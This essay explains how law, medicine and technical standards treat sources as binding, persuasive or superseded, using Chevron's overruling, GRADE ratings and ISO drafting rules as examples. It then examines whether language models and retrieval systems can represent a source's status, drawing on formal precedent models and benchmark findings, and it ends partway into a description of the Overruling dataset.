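# Whether AI models can learn which sources are binding, which are only persuasive and which are out of date

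## What makes a source binding in law, medicine and technical standards

Lawyers, doctors and engineers spend much of their training learning how much weight to give each written source. A judge must follow some texts whether or not she agrees with them, may weigh others as she sees fit, and must set aside those that later texts have replaced. Doctors and engineers sort their sources by different rules. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge collections of text that mix current law with repealed law and official rules with commentary. People now ask these models legal, medical and engineering questions, and researchers have begun to test whether the models can learn to sort sources as the professions do. Readers need to know the professions' rules to understand the results.

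A binding source is one that a decision-maker must follow on a given question, even if they disagree with it. A persuasive source is one they may consider but need not follow. Whether a source is binding or persuasive depends on the forum, which is the court, clinic or authority where someone decides the question. The same court opinion can bind a judge in Cleveland but be only persuasive to a judge in Seattle. A source is superseded when a later one has replaced all or part of it.

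Lawyers and doctors use "primary" and "secondary" differently. In law, a primary source is the law itself (statutes, regulations, court decisions), and a secondary source is a text about the law, such as a treatise. In medicine, a primary source is an original study, and a secondary source is a text that gathers and assesses such studies.

### Law

In United States federal law, the Constitution ranks above statutes passed by Congress, which rank above regulations issued by government agencies. A statute that conflicts with the Constitution is invalid, and so is a regulation that goes beyond the statute authorizing it. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), when a statute gives authority to an agency within constitutional limits, courts must respect that grant and ensure that the agency stays within it.

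A court decision's place in this hierarchy depends on the text it interprets. Congress can override a court's reading of a statute by amending the statute. A Supreme Court reading of the Constitution is much harder to override, since only a constitutional amendment or the Court itself can do it.

A court's decisions bind the courts below it. Federal trial courts, called district courts, sit under thirteen courts of appeals, which sit under the Supreme Court. Twelve of the courts of appeals cover regions known as circuits. Ohio is in the Sixth Circuit, with Kentucky, Michigan and Tennessee. A court of appeals normally decides cases in panels of three judges. Under the usual rule, as Judge Heytens of the Fourth Circuit states it, a panel's published opinion binds every later panel and every district court in that circuit unless the Supreme Court or the full court of appeals, sitting "en banc",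 abrogates it. The Sixth Circuit (2006) quoted its own version of this rule. A panel may, however, drop an earlier panel's ruling without the full court if the ruling is inconsistent with a later Supreme Court decision or, in a case governed by state law, a later decision of the state's supreme court. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Overrules Existing Precedent* describes this exception as rare.

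Courts at the same level do not bind one another. A decision of the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, binds nobody in Ohio, however recent or well argued it is. District judges do not bind one another either. Which decisions are binding also depends on the subject of the question. A federal judge in Ohio applying Ohio contract law follows the Supreme Court of Ohio on what that law is.

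A court whose published opinions are binding can also issue opinions that are only persuasive. Courts of appeals label many of their decisions "unpublished", which means that the judges did not intend them as precedent. The word is misleading, because anyone can read these decisions online. According to a ruling quoted on the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog, unpublished decisions in the Sixth Circuit do not bind later panels, though their reasoning may be "instructive".

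Only part of a published opinion is binding. That part is the holding, which is the court's ruling on the issue before it together with the reasoning essential to that ruling. Everything else is dictum, a remark in passing. If a court rules that a warehouse counts as a "building" under a statute and adds that a tent probably would not, the remark about the tent is dictum, and a later judge deciding a case about a tent may disagree with it. Justice Neil Gorsuch, concurring in the Supreme Court decision of 2024, traced the distinction back centuries and quoted Francis Bacon's description of dicta as "the vapours and fumes of law". Setzer, in *The Narrow View of Chevron Stare Decisis*, gives the standard test, which is whether the reasoning was necessary to the decision, but acknowledges that lawyers and judges do not always agree on what passes it. Judges seldom state which parts of an opinion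 are the holding, so a reader has to work it out from the facts of the case and the question the court had to answer.

Legal sources can also stop applying. A legislature can repeal a statute expressly or sometimes by passing a later law that is incompatible with it, and a court can overrule a precedent. A source's validity boundary is the date or event at which it stops applying. But a repealed statute often still governs events that took place while it was in force, so a lawyer with a dispute about a 2019 tax return may need the tax code as it stood in 2019.

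Lawyers use the term negative treatment when a later decision overrules, criticises or narrows an earlier one. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) classifies the forms this takes. A higher court may overrule a case, another court may criticise its reasoning, or a judge may distinguish it, which means finding that it does not apply to the new facts. An overruled case loses its authority, but a distinguished case still binds in the situations it does cover. Demir and Canbaz collected 239 pairs of cases that commercial editors had flagged as negative treatment. Of the 261 labels applied to these pairs, 30 marked a precedent as invalidated and 156 marked it as limited or distinguished. A case with a warning flag in a citator, a service that records how later decisions have treated earlier ones, therefore often still binds.

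A lower court must still follow a binding precedent that a higher court has criticized but not overruled. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, has quoted its own rule that judges there may not disregard a binding case that the Supreme Court has "only weakened, rather than directly overruled". Judge Rogers (2022) considered a similar problem for the Sixth Circuit. In 2005, that court had ruled on when a judgment under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for injuries, blocks a person's other claims in the same lawsuit. One side argued that language in three later Supreme Court cases had undone the ruling, but Rogers concluded that it had not and that the 2005 decision still bound the court. A careful reader of the later cases might reasonably have predicted that the precedent would not survive, but that prediction would not have helped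 a judge decide which rule to apply that day.

### Medicine

Medicine ranks its sources by how well they support a conclusion, and no body has the final say as a supreme court does in law. Expert opinion and reports of single patients rank lowest. Observational studies, which compare people who happened to get a treatment with people who did not, rank higher, and randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, rank higher still. A systematic review collects all the studies on a question by a method fixed in advance, judges their quality and, where it makes sense, pools their results.

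Medicine reverses the legal order of primary and secondary sources. In law, a statute outranks any treatise about it, however eminent the author, because the legislature has the power to make law and the author does not. In medicine, a systematic review usually outranks the single trials it covers, because it rests on more patients and is less exposed to one team's luck or mistakes. A model that always preferred primary sources, or always preferred secondary ones, would therefore make mistakes in one of the two fields.

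Unlike a binding precedent, the medical ranking of evidence gives way to a good enough reason. In 1991 Koon Teo and colleagues pooled seven small trials of intravenous magnesium after a heart attack and found that it cut deaths by about half. Four years later a single trial called ISIS-4, with some 58,000 patients, found no benefit. Doctors sided with ISIS-4, even though pooled trials usually rank above a single trial.

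To write a guideline, a professional society or public body convenes a panel, which reads the reviews of the evidence and recommends what to do for a given kind of patient. Most panels now use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which Gordon Guyatt and colleagues presented in the *BMJ* in 2008. A panel that uses GRADE gives two ratings. The first is the certainty, or quality, of the evidence, which is rated high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and observational evidence at low. The panel lowers the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, imprecise estimates, a poor match between the patients studied and the patients in question, or signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. It can also raise the rating of observational evidence, for instance when an effect is very large.

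The other rating is the strength of the recommendation. A strong recommendation ("we recommend") means the panel thinks nearly all informed patients would want the treatment, while a weak or conditional one ("we suggest") means the right choice depends on the patient. *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* (Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues, 2026) explains that panels word weak recommendations cautiously to leave room for individual decisions.

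The strength of a recommendation and the quality of its evidence tend to rise together, but knowing one isn't enough to safely infer the other. Maida and colleagues extracted 59 statements from four European guidelines on colorectal disease. Their counts imply that 34 were strong recommendations on high- or moderate-quality evidence, 8 were weak on low-quality evidence, 10 were strong on low-quality evidence and 7 were weak on better evidence. A panel can reasonably give a strong recommendation on low-quality evidence when the alternative is likely to be fatal. It can also reasonably give a weak one for a well-studied treatment when the benefit is modest and patients differ a good deal in how they weigh it against the side effects.

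Even a strong recommendation is seldom legally binding, because the societies that write guidelines cannot make law. A doctor who departs from a guideline breaks no rule merely by doing so, but she may have to explain herself, and in a malpractice suit the lawyers will probably cite the guideline as evidence of what competent doctors do. Other authorities can make a guideline binding. A hospital can make following it a condition of employment, and an insurer can refuse to pay for any other treatment. In England, regulations require the health service to fund treatments that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommends in its technology appraisals, but not those it recommends only in its clinical guidelines.

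Drug regulators have legal power. In April 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval of Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, after a follow-up trial failed to confirm that it worked. From that day nobody could lawfully ship the drug between states. The trial did not have legal force, but it gave doctors a reason to stop using Makena and gave the agency grounds to act. A US approval is binding on the manufacturer, limiting what it may sell and the uses for which it may promote a drug. It is largely persuasive for doctors deciding which patients should get the drug, because they may generally prescribe it for purposes the agency never reviewed.

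### Technical standards

A technical standard sets out how to make, test or describe something, such as the dimensions that let a flange from one factory fit a pipe from another. Most standards come from private bodies such as ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. On its own, a standard has about as much legal force as a medical guideline. *Machine-Interpretable Engineering Design Standards for Valve Specification* (Gjerver, Frostad and colleagues, 2025) lists what makes companies comply: access to markets, the need for parts to work together, commercial contracts, insurers' demands and, in some cases, regulation. Building codes come closer to law. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models and Evaluating Retrieval Methods for Improved Question Answering* (Aqib, Hamza and colleagues, 2025) calls them legal documents that government agencies develop. But the code it examines, the National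 Building Code of Canada, is a model that takes effect where a province or other authority adopts it.

Standards writers mark binding force word by word, which judges hardly ever do. Under the drafting rules of ISO and IEC, the two largest international standards bodies, "shall" expresses a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. Anyone who claims to comply with a standard has to meet every applicable "shall" but can depart from a "should". Gjerver and colleagues describe a data sheet for a ball valve whose maximum design pressure "shall be no more than" 18.4 bar at a maximum design temperature of 50°C. A summary that replaced "shall" with "should" would turn this safety limit into advice, and the sentence would still read smoothly.

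The drafting rules also divide a document into normative text, which sets requirements, and informative text, which only explains. Notes and examples are informative, and an annex may be either, depending on its heading. Much of the normative content is in tables. One table in the ASME valve standard limits the working pressure of a Class 150 valve in certain stainless steels to 275 pounds per square inch up to 100°F and 235 at 200°F, and an engineer must follow those limits just as if they were written in sentences with "shall". Standards also rely heavily on one another. A single valve may involve as many as 20 standards and data sheets, according to Gjerver and colleagues. If one standard cites another with a year, only that edition applies; otherwise, the latest edition applies.

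Publishers revise standards at different intervals. The editions that Gjerver and colleagues listed as current for piping and valves dated mostly from 2017 to 2024, with one from 1991, so the year alone does not show whether a standard is still in force. "In force" can mean either that the publisher has not replaced the edition or that the law requires it. An edition the publisher has replaced can still be legally binding if a legislature or agency wrote it into law by name, because the publisher cannot amend the law.

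When an American federal agency adopts a private standard by reference, the Code of Federal Regulations limits the adoption to the edition the government approved and excludes later revisions. For example, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's rule on eye protection at work, as revised in March 2016, accepts goggles and safety glasses that comply with the 1989, 2003 or 2010 edition of a standard called Z87.1. The publisher had already released a 2015 edition by then and released another in 2020, but neither replaced the editions named in the rule. An employer who buys equipment made only to a newer edition has to rely on a separate clause, which allows equipment that the employer can show is at least as effective. A model trained to prefer recent sources would be likely to name the newest edition even when asked which editions the federal rule accepts.

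### One question in an Ohio court

Suppose a federal trial judge in Cleveland must decide in December 2026 what a phrase in a federal statute means. The lawyers give her a published Sixth Circuit decision from 2009, a Ninth Circuit decision from 2025 that reads the phrase the other way, and a respected treatise that supports the Ninth Circuit's reading. They also give her a 1998 decision that upheld a government agency's reading under a doctrine called *Chevron*.

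The first three sources are easy to classify. The Sixth Circuit decision binds her if its reading of the phrase was part of the holding and neither the full Sixth Circuit nor the Supreme Court has displaced it. The Ninth Circuit decision is only persuasive, even though it is newer and may be better reasoned. The treatise is also only persuasive, because it is a secondary source. She may write that she finds the Ninth Circuit decision and the treatise more convincing, but she must still follow the Sixth Circuit decision.

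*Chevron* was a 1984 Supreme Court decision about the Clean Air Act. The doctrine it established required federal courts to defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute that the agency administers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Overrules Chevron Framework* (2024). A judge first looked for a clear answer from Congress. If she found none, she accepted the agency's reading so long as it was permissible, even if she thought another reading was better. In those cases the agency's interpretation was in effect a binding source.

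On June 28, 2024, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright*. Judges must now use their own judgment to find the best reading of a statute, and may not defer to an agency simply because the statute is ambiguous. They may still consult the agency, whose view can have "power to persuade, if lacking power to control". The decision moved a whole class of documents from binding to persuasive in a day, without changing their text. The Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under *Chevron* since 2016, and many lawyers expected its end, but lower courts relied on the doctrine until it was overruled, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*. They had to because, in the Supreme Court's words, lower courts are bound by "even our crumbling precedents".

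The Court overruled *Chevron* but wrote that it did "not call into question prior cases" that had relied on the doctrine, and that their holdings "that specific agency actions are lawful" remain subject to statutory *stare decisis*, the practice of standing by earlier decisions about what a statute means. A court needs a special justification to overrule such a holding, and the old case's reliance on *Chevron* does not count as one. A lawyer therefore can't dismiss the result of the 1998 decision just because its method, deference to the agency, is out of date.

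Courts and scholars still disagree about how far that protection reaches. Setzer summarises the possibilities that Nash (2025) identified for cases decided under the old test. An old case might bind the agency to the interpretation the court upheld, or it might leave the agency free to adopt any reasonable interpretation, to choose between the upheld interpretation and the best one, or to settle somewhere between those two. Setzer adds a narrower possibility, that the old case protects only the particular rule or order it upheld, so courts would review a new agency action afresh even if it relied on the same interpretation. Sixth Circuit panels have taken this narrow view. When the Federal Communications Commission tried in 2024 to regulate internet providers as common carriers, a panel held that a 2005 Supreme Court decision about an earlier commission ruling did not control the case, because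 the 2024 order was a different agency action. The Ninth Circuit, by contrast, has continued to follow an immigration precedent as a binding interpretation of the statute.

Setzer sees some logic in the narrow view, since courts under *Chevron* decided only whether a reading was permissible, which is no longer the question. But he doubts that the Supreme Court meant to unsettle so much law. In immigration, where agencies make policy case by case, the narrow view would protect almost nothing. Mulvey and Pepson (2026), in *Express Delegation After Loper Bright*, report a later Sixth Circuit decision that looks broader. In a dispute over home-care workers, the majority treated a 2007 Supreme Court case as controlling even though that case had upheld a different regulation with the opposite effect. The decision may be less of a reversal than it seems, because the statute expressly told the Labor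 Department to define the terms at issue, and *Loper Bright* leaves such grants of authority in place. *Yanez Piedra and Statutory Stare Decisis After Loper Bright* (2026), a commentary from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group whose counsel litigated *Loper Bright*, described the question as open in September 2026. The Supreme Court had sent back a case that could have settled it, as the parties requested.

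Whether the 1998 decision binds the judge in Cleveland depends on which court decided it and what it upheld. If it came from another circuit, it never bound her, and its reasoning now carries less weight than it did. If the Supreme Court decided it and upheld the very regulation in front of her, it binds her. If the Supreme Court upheld the same reading in some other agency action, she has to work out what the Sixth Circuit's recent decisions require, and a competent answer would tell her that the point is unsettled rather than call the case "overruled" or "good law".

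### How a source reaches a model

A model can encounter any of these sources in three ways, the first of which is training. Developers adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts text well. What it learns about *Chevron* or GRADE is spread across those parameters, with no file that anyone could look up or delete. A closed-book answer draws on this knowledge alone, with no document supplied. That knowledge depends on the mix of training texts. Federal courts cited *Chevron* more than 18,000 times in four decades, according to the Harvard Law Review's *How Much of the Regulatory State is Safe Post–Loper Bright?*, and a model trained on those opinions has had far more examples of the doctrine being treated as good law than of it being overruled. Publishers own technical standards and sell them, sometimes for over $100 each, and buyers may not copy them, as Gjerver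 and colleagues point out, so a model may know a standard mainly from what other people have written about it. Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on a narrower set of examples. In the versions that need less computation, which Aqib and colleagues describe, they freeze most of the parameters and change only a few.

A model can also get information from its prompt, the text it receives along with a question. The prompt may include a pasted statute, a whole guideline, or an instruction to answer under Ohio law as of a certain date. It can correct what the model learned in training, but it can also mislead the model if the user pastes in an old edition without noticing.

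The remaining way is retrieval, usually in a design called retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for documents and gives them to the model before it answers. Aqib and colleagues lay out the steps for a building code. The system cuts the code into passages and turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the system turns that into an embedding as well and compares it with the stored ones. A common measure is cosine similarity,

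similarity = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖),

where q is the embedding of the question and p that of a passage. The value is highest when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The system passes the best few matches to the model, which writes the answer. Older search methods count shared words instead, giving more weight to rare ones, and in their tests on the Canadian code Aqib and colleagues got the most reliable results from a search engine of that older kind, Elasticsearch.

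Neither kind of score accounts for who issued a passage, whom it binds or whether it is still in force. A clause from a replaced edition often shares most of its wording with the clause that replaced it, so the two get nearly the same score. Unless the designers also record each passage's edition, issuing body and status, and use them in the search, the model gets whichever text is closest to the wording of the question.

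## Why authority is not the same as reliability

Adding a rating of each source's trustworthiness could improve the search scores just described. This would help a lot in medicine, but in law it would still sometimes point a judge to the wrong source, for a reason legal philosophers identified long before language models existed.

### Following a source because of where it came from

H. L. A. Hart, a British legal philosopher, argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that officials tell which rules are law by using a further rule they share, which he called the rule of recognition. His chapter *The Foundations of a Legal System* lists forms this rule can take, such as reference to an authoritative text, an act of a legislature or past court decisions. Officials look for a feature that Hart, as quoted in *In Defense of Hart*, called "a conclusive affirmative indication" that a rule is one of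 the group's. The usual tests concern a rule's origin. To find out whether a clause is federal law, a judge checks whether Congress enacted it, not whether it was a good idea. Joseph Raz, Hart's former student, objected in *The Concept of a Legal System* that the ultimate test need not itself be a law, but this doesn't affect the point about origin.

Raz explained how accepting an authority changes a person's reasoning. Suppose two neighbours ask an arbitrator to decide where a fence should go, and the arbitrator weighs their arguments about old maps and drainage before deciding. If one neighbour then weighed the decision alongside her own arguments, she would count the maps and the drainage twice, and the arbitration would settle nothing. Raz writes, in a passage quoted in Himma's *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, that such a decision is "not just another reason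 to be added to the others". It is meant to replace the reasons it depends on. Philosophers call this the pre-emption thesis.

Under Raz's normal justification thesis, as Himma states it, an authority is justified to the extent that people are more likely to do what reason requires by following it than by following their own judgement. Suppose a higher court gets 80 of every 100 hard questions right, and a trial judge working alone gets 70. If she follows the court only when she agrees with it, she still gets only 70. Unless she can identify the court's mistakes, she benefits from its better record only by also following it when she thinks it is wrong. The court's general reliability can therefore justify its authority, even though each decision binds her whether or not that decision is reliable.

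Other philosophers doubt that accuracy is enough to confer authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz tried to answer the common criticism that political authority needs a special bond between rulers and ruled. In *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, Star and Delmas report that Stephen Darwall would replace Raz's account with a "second-personal" one, which rests on one person's standing to make demands of another. The critics have a point about courts. A judge in Cleveland has no duty to follow South Africa's Constitutional Court, even if it is wiser about free speech than the Sixth Circuit.

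Schauer (2008), in *Authority and Authorities*, applies these ideas to the sources that lawyers cite. He argues that a binding source gives a content-independent reason, meaning that its force comes from who issued it, not from what it says. In 1916 New York's highest court held, in *MacPherson v. Buick*, that a manufacturer could be liable to people who had not bought from it directly. Lower courts in New York then had to rule the same way, even if their judges thought the decision was a bad one. Schauer quotes a federal appeals judge who in 1997 followed a Supreme Court opinion that he believed "inimical to the Constitution". He adds that a trial judge in Manhattan must follow the Second Circuit "even if he thinks that the judges of the Second Circuit are morons". Edmundson (2008), in *Schauer on Precedent in the U.S. Supreme Court*, likewise says that following a precedent in this sense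 means disregarding how persuasive its reasoning would be on its own.

### Whether "persuasive authority" is authority

The phrase "persuasive authority" looks like a contradiction on this account. A judge who is convinced by the reasoning in another state's opinion has learned something from it, as she might from a friend. Schauer prefers to call such sources "optional".

In Schauer's view, optional sources can still have authority. A Tenth Circuit judge who feels out of her depth in securities law may follow the Second Circuit, which includes New York, because she trusts its expertise more than her own judgement. She may do so even if she suspects that its decision is wrong. She is then relying on the source rather than its arguments, although nobody requires her to. Courts also often cite what "most courts have held" without describing those courts' reasoning. *Reasoning with persuasive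 precedent* (2017) criticises Schauer's account, though it grants that he has identified some important features of such sources.

The dispute is partly about words, but it affects what a model would have to learn. An optional source can gain influence through its arguments or its author's record, and a good estimate of reliability could capture much of both. Neither explains why a binding source must be followed. The boundary between optional and binding sources also shifts with practice. No rule makes the *Handbook of Massachusetts Evidence* binding, but by 2008 the state's two appellate courts had cited it more than a thousand times, and Schauer thinks only a brave or foolhardy Massachusetts lawyer would ignore it.

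### The argument about models

Applied to language models, the argument runs as follows.

1. A binding source gives a judge a reason to follow it that does not depend on whether she thinks it is correct.
2. In some cases, therefore, she must follow a source she thinks is probably wrong over one she thinks is probably right.
3. A model that only estimates reliability gives each source a probability of being right and adopts the answer that comes out most probable.
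4. In those cases the model adopts an answer that the judge may not give.

More accurate estimates would not help, because the argument works even if every estimate is perfect.

Suppose the judge in Cleveland must decide whether a treaty on airline accidents covers a certain kind of injury. The Sixth Circuit has held that it does not, and a British court, reading the same words, has held that it does. Taking each decision on its own, she thinks the Sixth Circuit's is 30% likely to be correct and the British one 90%. They cannot both be right, so she has to combine the figures. If she started with no view and the two courts' errors are independent, the odds in favour of the British answer are

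(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.9 / 0.1) = 21 to 1.

That leaves the precedent with a chance of about 4.5%, and she must still follow it.

A designer might try to repair the model by giving binding sources extra weight. In *Second-Order Reasons*, Perry describes the ordinary way of settling a conflict between reasons, which is to weigh them all and choose the action with the most support. He is among the critics of Raz who think that a reason that supposedly replaces others is really a heavy one on the same scale. If the designer multiplies the weight of a binding source by 100, the precedent wins by 100 to 21. But a second British decision as good as the first raises the odds against the precedent from 21 to 189, and the model abandons it. The judge would still follow the precedent after ten more British decisions. A far larger multiplier would get nearly every such case right, but the designer would first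 have to solve the original problem of working out which sources are binding.

Giving binding sources infinite weight would also be wrong because, as Schauer points out, a source can have authority without being absolute. In 1889 New York's highest court refused to let Elmer Palmer inherit from the man he had murdered, although the statute on wills, read literally, entitled him to the inheritance. So courts can depart from a binding source, but only on grounds that the legal system accepts, and a lower court's belief that the source is probably mistaken isn't normally one of them.

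When the Sixth and Ninth Circuits read a federal statute in opposite ways, trial judges in Cleveland and Seattle must follow different readings. Whether a reading is correct doesn't depend on the city, so a model that considers only which reading is correct will give both judges the same answer and mislead at least one of them about which reading to follow.

This rules out only one kind of model. Language models learn to predict text, and court opinions contain many examples of judges following decisions they dislike. A model could learn that pattern, and experiments can test whether it does.

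### The reply that "binding" is only a prediction

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1897 that by "the law" he meant predictions of what courts will do. If he was right, calling a precedent binding means that courts will probably follow it, and a model only has to predict what courts will do. This definition leaves out reliability, because courts may follow a precedent that is wrong. In the treaty case, the chance that the judge will follow the precedent may be 95%, while the chance that it is correct is 4.5%.

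The reply is hard to accept as an account of what "binding" means, because the judge herself can't decide a case by forecasting her own ruling. EBSCO's *The Concept of Law by H. L. A. Hart* summarises Hart's complaint that Holmes and the earlier theorist John Austin neglected the internal aspect of rules, meaning the point of view of people who use a rule to guide their own conduct and to criticise other people's. Hart imagined a game of "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer says. In an ordinary game the scorer's word may also be final, but he is supposed to apply a rule and can get it wrong. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* notes that Hart accepted that judges have some discretion, and denied only that it turns their work into that game. A trial judge who overlooks a binding precedent has made a mistake even if every lawyer in town expected it, and a model that accurately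 forecast her ruling would have given her bad advice.

Forecasting an outcome also differs from following the law when a precedent is likely to be overruled. A model that forecast the final outcome would drop the precedent early, while a trial judge has to keep following it, as lower courts did with *Chevron*. In *When Precedents Clash*, Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024) rule out "anticipatory overruling" in their formal model of common-law courts, so a lower court can't abandon a precedent because it expects a higher court to do so. A follower of Holmes could answer that the model should forecast the next court up, not the last one, which works in most cases. But Supreme Court justices have no higher court to forecast, and they still have to decide how far their own precedents bind them.

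A client deciding whether to settle a lawsuit may need exactly this kind of forecast of what the court will do. Judges usually follow binding precedents, so a model that forecasts courts' decisions and a model that applies the rules will give the same answer in most ordinary cases. Researchers can tell the models apart only in cases where their answers differ.

### Medicine as a test of the argument

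A doctor with the same numbers should decide differently. Suppose a guideline recommends one drug and a large new trial favours another, and she thinks the guideline is 30% likely to be right and the trial 90%. Unless some other rule intervenes, she should go with the trial, just as doctors sided with ISIS-4 over the earlier pooled trials of magnesium. She normally relies on a guideline because the people who wrote it know more than she does, which is also why the Tenth Circuit judge relies on the Second Circuit. That reason no longer applies once she has good grounds to think they got this one wrong.

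Schauer notes that legal systems often specify who the authorities are, so a judge is neither required nor entitled to choose them herself. For most questions, a doctor has no such list of authorities and has to work out whom to trust. Schauer also quotes Judge Richard Posner's remark that the role of authority and hierarchy in law would be "inimical to scientific inquiry". Schauer thinks Posner exaggerates, since scientists constantly rely on results they have not checked, but he accepts that authority matters far more in law than in science.

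A model that estimated reliability well would do most of what medicine needs. It would fail where someone has the power to make a source binding, such as a compulsory hospital protocol or an edition of a technical standard that a law names. It would also misjudge the strength of a recommendation, which depends partly on what patients want.

### What a model has to represent

A reliability score attaches one number to a source, or at best one to each claim in it. A source's status depends on more than that:

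status = f(source, question, forum, date, facts),

where the result is binding, persuasive or no longer in force. The judge in Cleveland had to follow the Sixth Circuit's 2009 decision, but a change in any of the last four inputs could free a judge from it: a question the court touched on only in passing, a case in Seattle, a later overruling, or facts different enough to distinguish.

*Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) sets out what a court would need from an AI system. An old version of a law can still govern old events, so a model needs the dates of both the events and the decision. A special law displaces a general one, so the model may have to establish that someone is a consumer before it can tell which statute governs. It also has to judge which similarities between two cases matter legally, and similar wording is a poor guide. Linna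 and Linna doubted that the systems of 2025 could do all this, but they argued from legal requirements and did not test any models.

### Precedents with courts and dates

Researchers in AI and law have written parts of this function down. In the philosopher John Horty's approach, a case consists of an outcome and a set of factors, which are facts that favour one side. If the plaintiff won a precedent, the plaintiff must also win any new case that has all the same factors in her favour and no additional ones against her. The same holds for defendants.

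*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) gives an example in which two precedents require opposite outcomes in a new dispute over trade secrets. In Case 1, the plaintiff had guarded her secret but had also told outsiders, and anyone could have worked it out by taking the product apart. She won. In Case 2, the plaintiff had guarded the secret and the defendant had obtained it by deceit, but the product could again be taken apart. The defendant won. The new dispute, Case 3, has all four facts. Under Case 1 the plaintiff must win, because she has the same facts against her as the earlier plaintiff and the deceit also counts in her favour. Under Case 2 the defendant must win, because the defendant has the same facts against them as the earlier defendant and the disclosure to outsiders also counts in their favour.

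Horty avoided such clashes by assuming that past decisions are consistent. Di Florio and colleagues drop that assumption and add courts and dates. In their model an earlier case s′ can bind a new case s when

s′ R s, s′ <ₜ s and c′ B c.

In words, the earlier case s′ is relevant to s on its facts, and the court c′ that decided s′ has binding authority over the court c deciding s. Such a case loses its force if a court with the power to overrule it has done so, and it can lose its force if the court that decided it went against a precedent that bound that court. Lawyers call a decision made in ignorance of a binding one *per incuriam*, "through lack of care". When the remaining precedents conflict, the judge follows the latest decision of the highest court.

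These rules settle the trade-secret dispute once we know the court and date of each case. Suppose the English Court of Appeal decided Case 1 for the plaintiff in 2015, and the High Court, one level down, decided Case 2 for the defendant in 2019 without noticing Case 1. Case 3 is now before the High Court. The plaintiff in Case 2 was in a stronger position than the plaintiff who won Case 1, so Case 1 governed and the High Court had no power to depart from it. Case 2 is therefore *per incuriam*, so the High Court may disregard it and the plaintiff wins Case 3. Now suppose the UK Supreme Court decided Case 2 instead, with the facts and outcomes of both precedents unchanged. It had the power to overrule the Court of Appeal and did so by deciding for the defendant, so the defendant wins Case 3.

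Di Florio and colleagues also work through a longer example, with six relevant precedents and a new case before the High Court.

| Precedent, oldest first | Winner | Effect on the new case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plaintiff | None: the Supreme Court decided it, then overruled it in precedent 3 |
| 2 | Plaintiff | Binds, but comes from a lower court than precedent 3 |
| 3 | Defendant | Binds and prevails, as a Supreme Court decision |
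| 4 | Plaintiff | None: the court went against precedent 3 without the power to do so |
| 5 | Defendant | None: a county court decided it |
| 6 | Plaintiff | None: a county court decided it |

The defendant must win, but a model that counted precedents would choose the plaintiff, four to two, and so would a model that preferred the newest precedent.

A program cannot always work out a precedent's status from the decisions that cite it directly. If the decision that seemed to overrule a precedent was made *per incuriam*, the precedent revives, so the program has to trace the whole chain of decisions. A decision can also be wrong by the legal system's own standards and still bind the courts below. Di Florio and colleagues cite an English case, *Cassell v Broome*, for the rule that the Court of Appeal could not disregard a decision of the House of Lords, then the highest court, even if the Lords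 had made it *per incuriam*.

The formal models take the relevant precedents as given, but much of a lawyer's skill goes into deciding which precedents are relevant. They also treat a court as either binding or not, although Di Florio and colleagues acknowledge that this can depend on context. If equally high courts issue conflicting decisions at the same time, the rules permit both outcomes, and the right answer is that the law is unsettled. Linna and Linna call writing out all the rules and exceptions of a legal system "a monumental undertaking", which is one reason to ask whether language models can learn them from text.

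### Three levels of evidence

The least a study can show is that a model states a source's status correctly. For example, a model might answer that the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024 when asked whether the case is good law. But it may have memorised that sentence, and may still apply *Chevron* when someone asks about an agency's rule without naming the case.

A study gives stronger evidence if it shows that the model's answer depends on the source's status. Researchers can keep the wording of the sources fixed and change only the forum, the date or the name of the court. If the Sixth and Ninth Circuits have issued conflicting decisions, the answer should change when the case moves from Cleveland to Seattle, but not when researchers make the persuasive decision longer, newer or better argued.

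Showing that a model applies the rule to new cases is the hardest part. To do this, researchers need to use sources the model cannot have seen, such as precedents from an invented court system, and vary several inputs at once.

A model can do well on parts of a legal task and still fail at the whole. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026) tested six models from 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which have all since been overtaken. They used artificial trade-secret cases built from factors like those above, with 253 test items for each task. The models were highly accurate at listing the differences that might make a precedent a poor match for a new case. When they had to judge whether a lawyer could emphasise or play down one given difference, accuracy ranged from 65% to 92%. When they had to find every difference significant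 enough to justify another outcome, it fell to between 11% and 34%. The scoring was strict, since one missing or extra item made the whole list wrong, and the cases involved no courts or dates. Still, the listing task alone would have made the models seem good at distinguishing precedents.

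## Tests on overruled and weakened court decisions

In most tests of whether models recognise a precedent's status, researchers give a model all or part of a court opinion and ask how that opinion treats an earlier decision. A correct answer shows only that the model can state a source's status when given the relevant text. Lawyers do need this skill, because courts usually announce in a later opinion that a precedent has lost its force.

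### Single sentences

Thayer, deLevie and colleagues released the Overruling dataset, which contains 2,400 sentences from court opinions. A model has to identify the sentences that overrule an earlier decision. Attorneys selected the overruling sentences by hand, and Casetext, a legal research company, drew the rest at random from its collection of case law.

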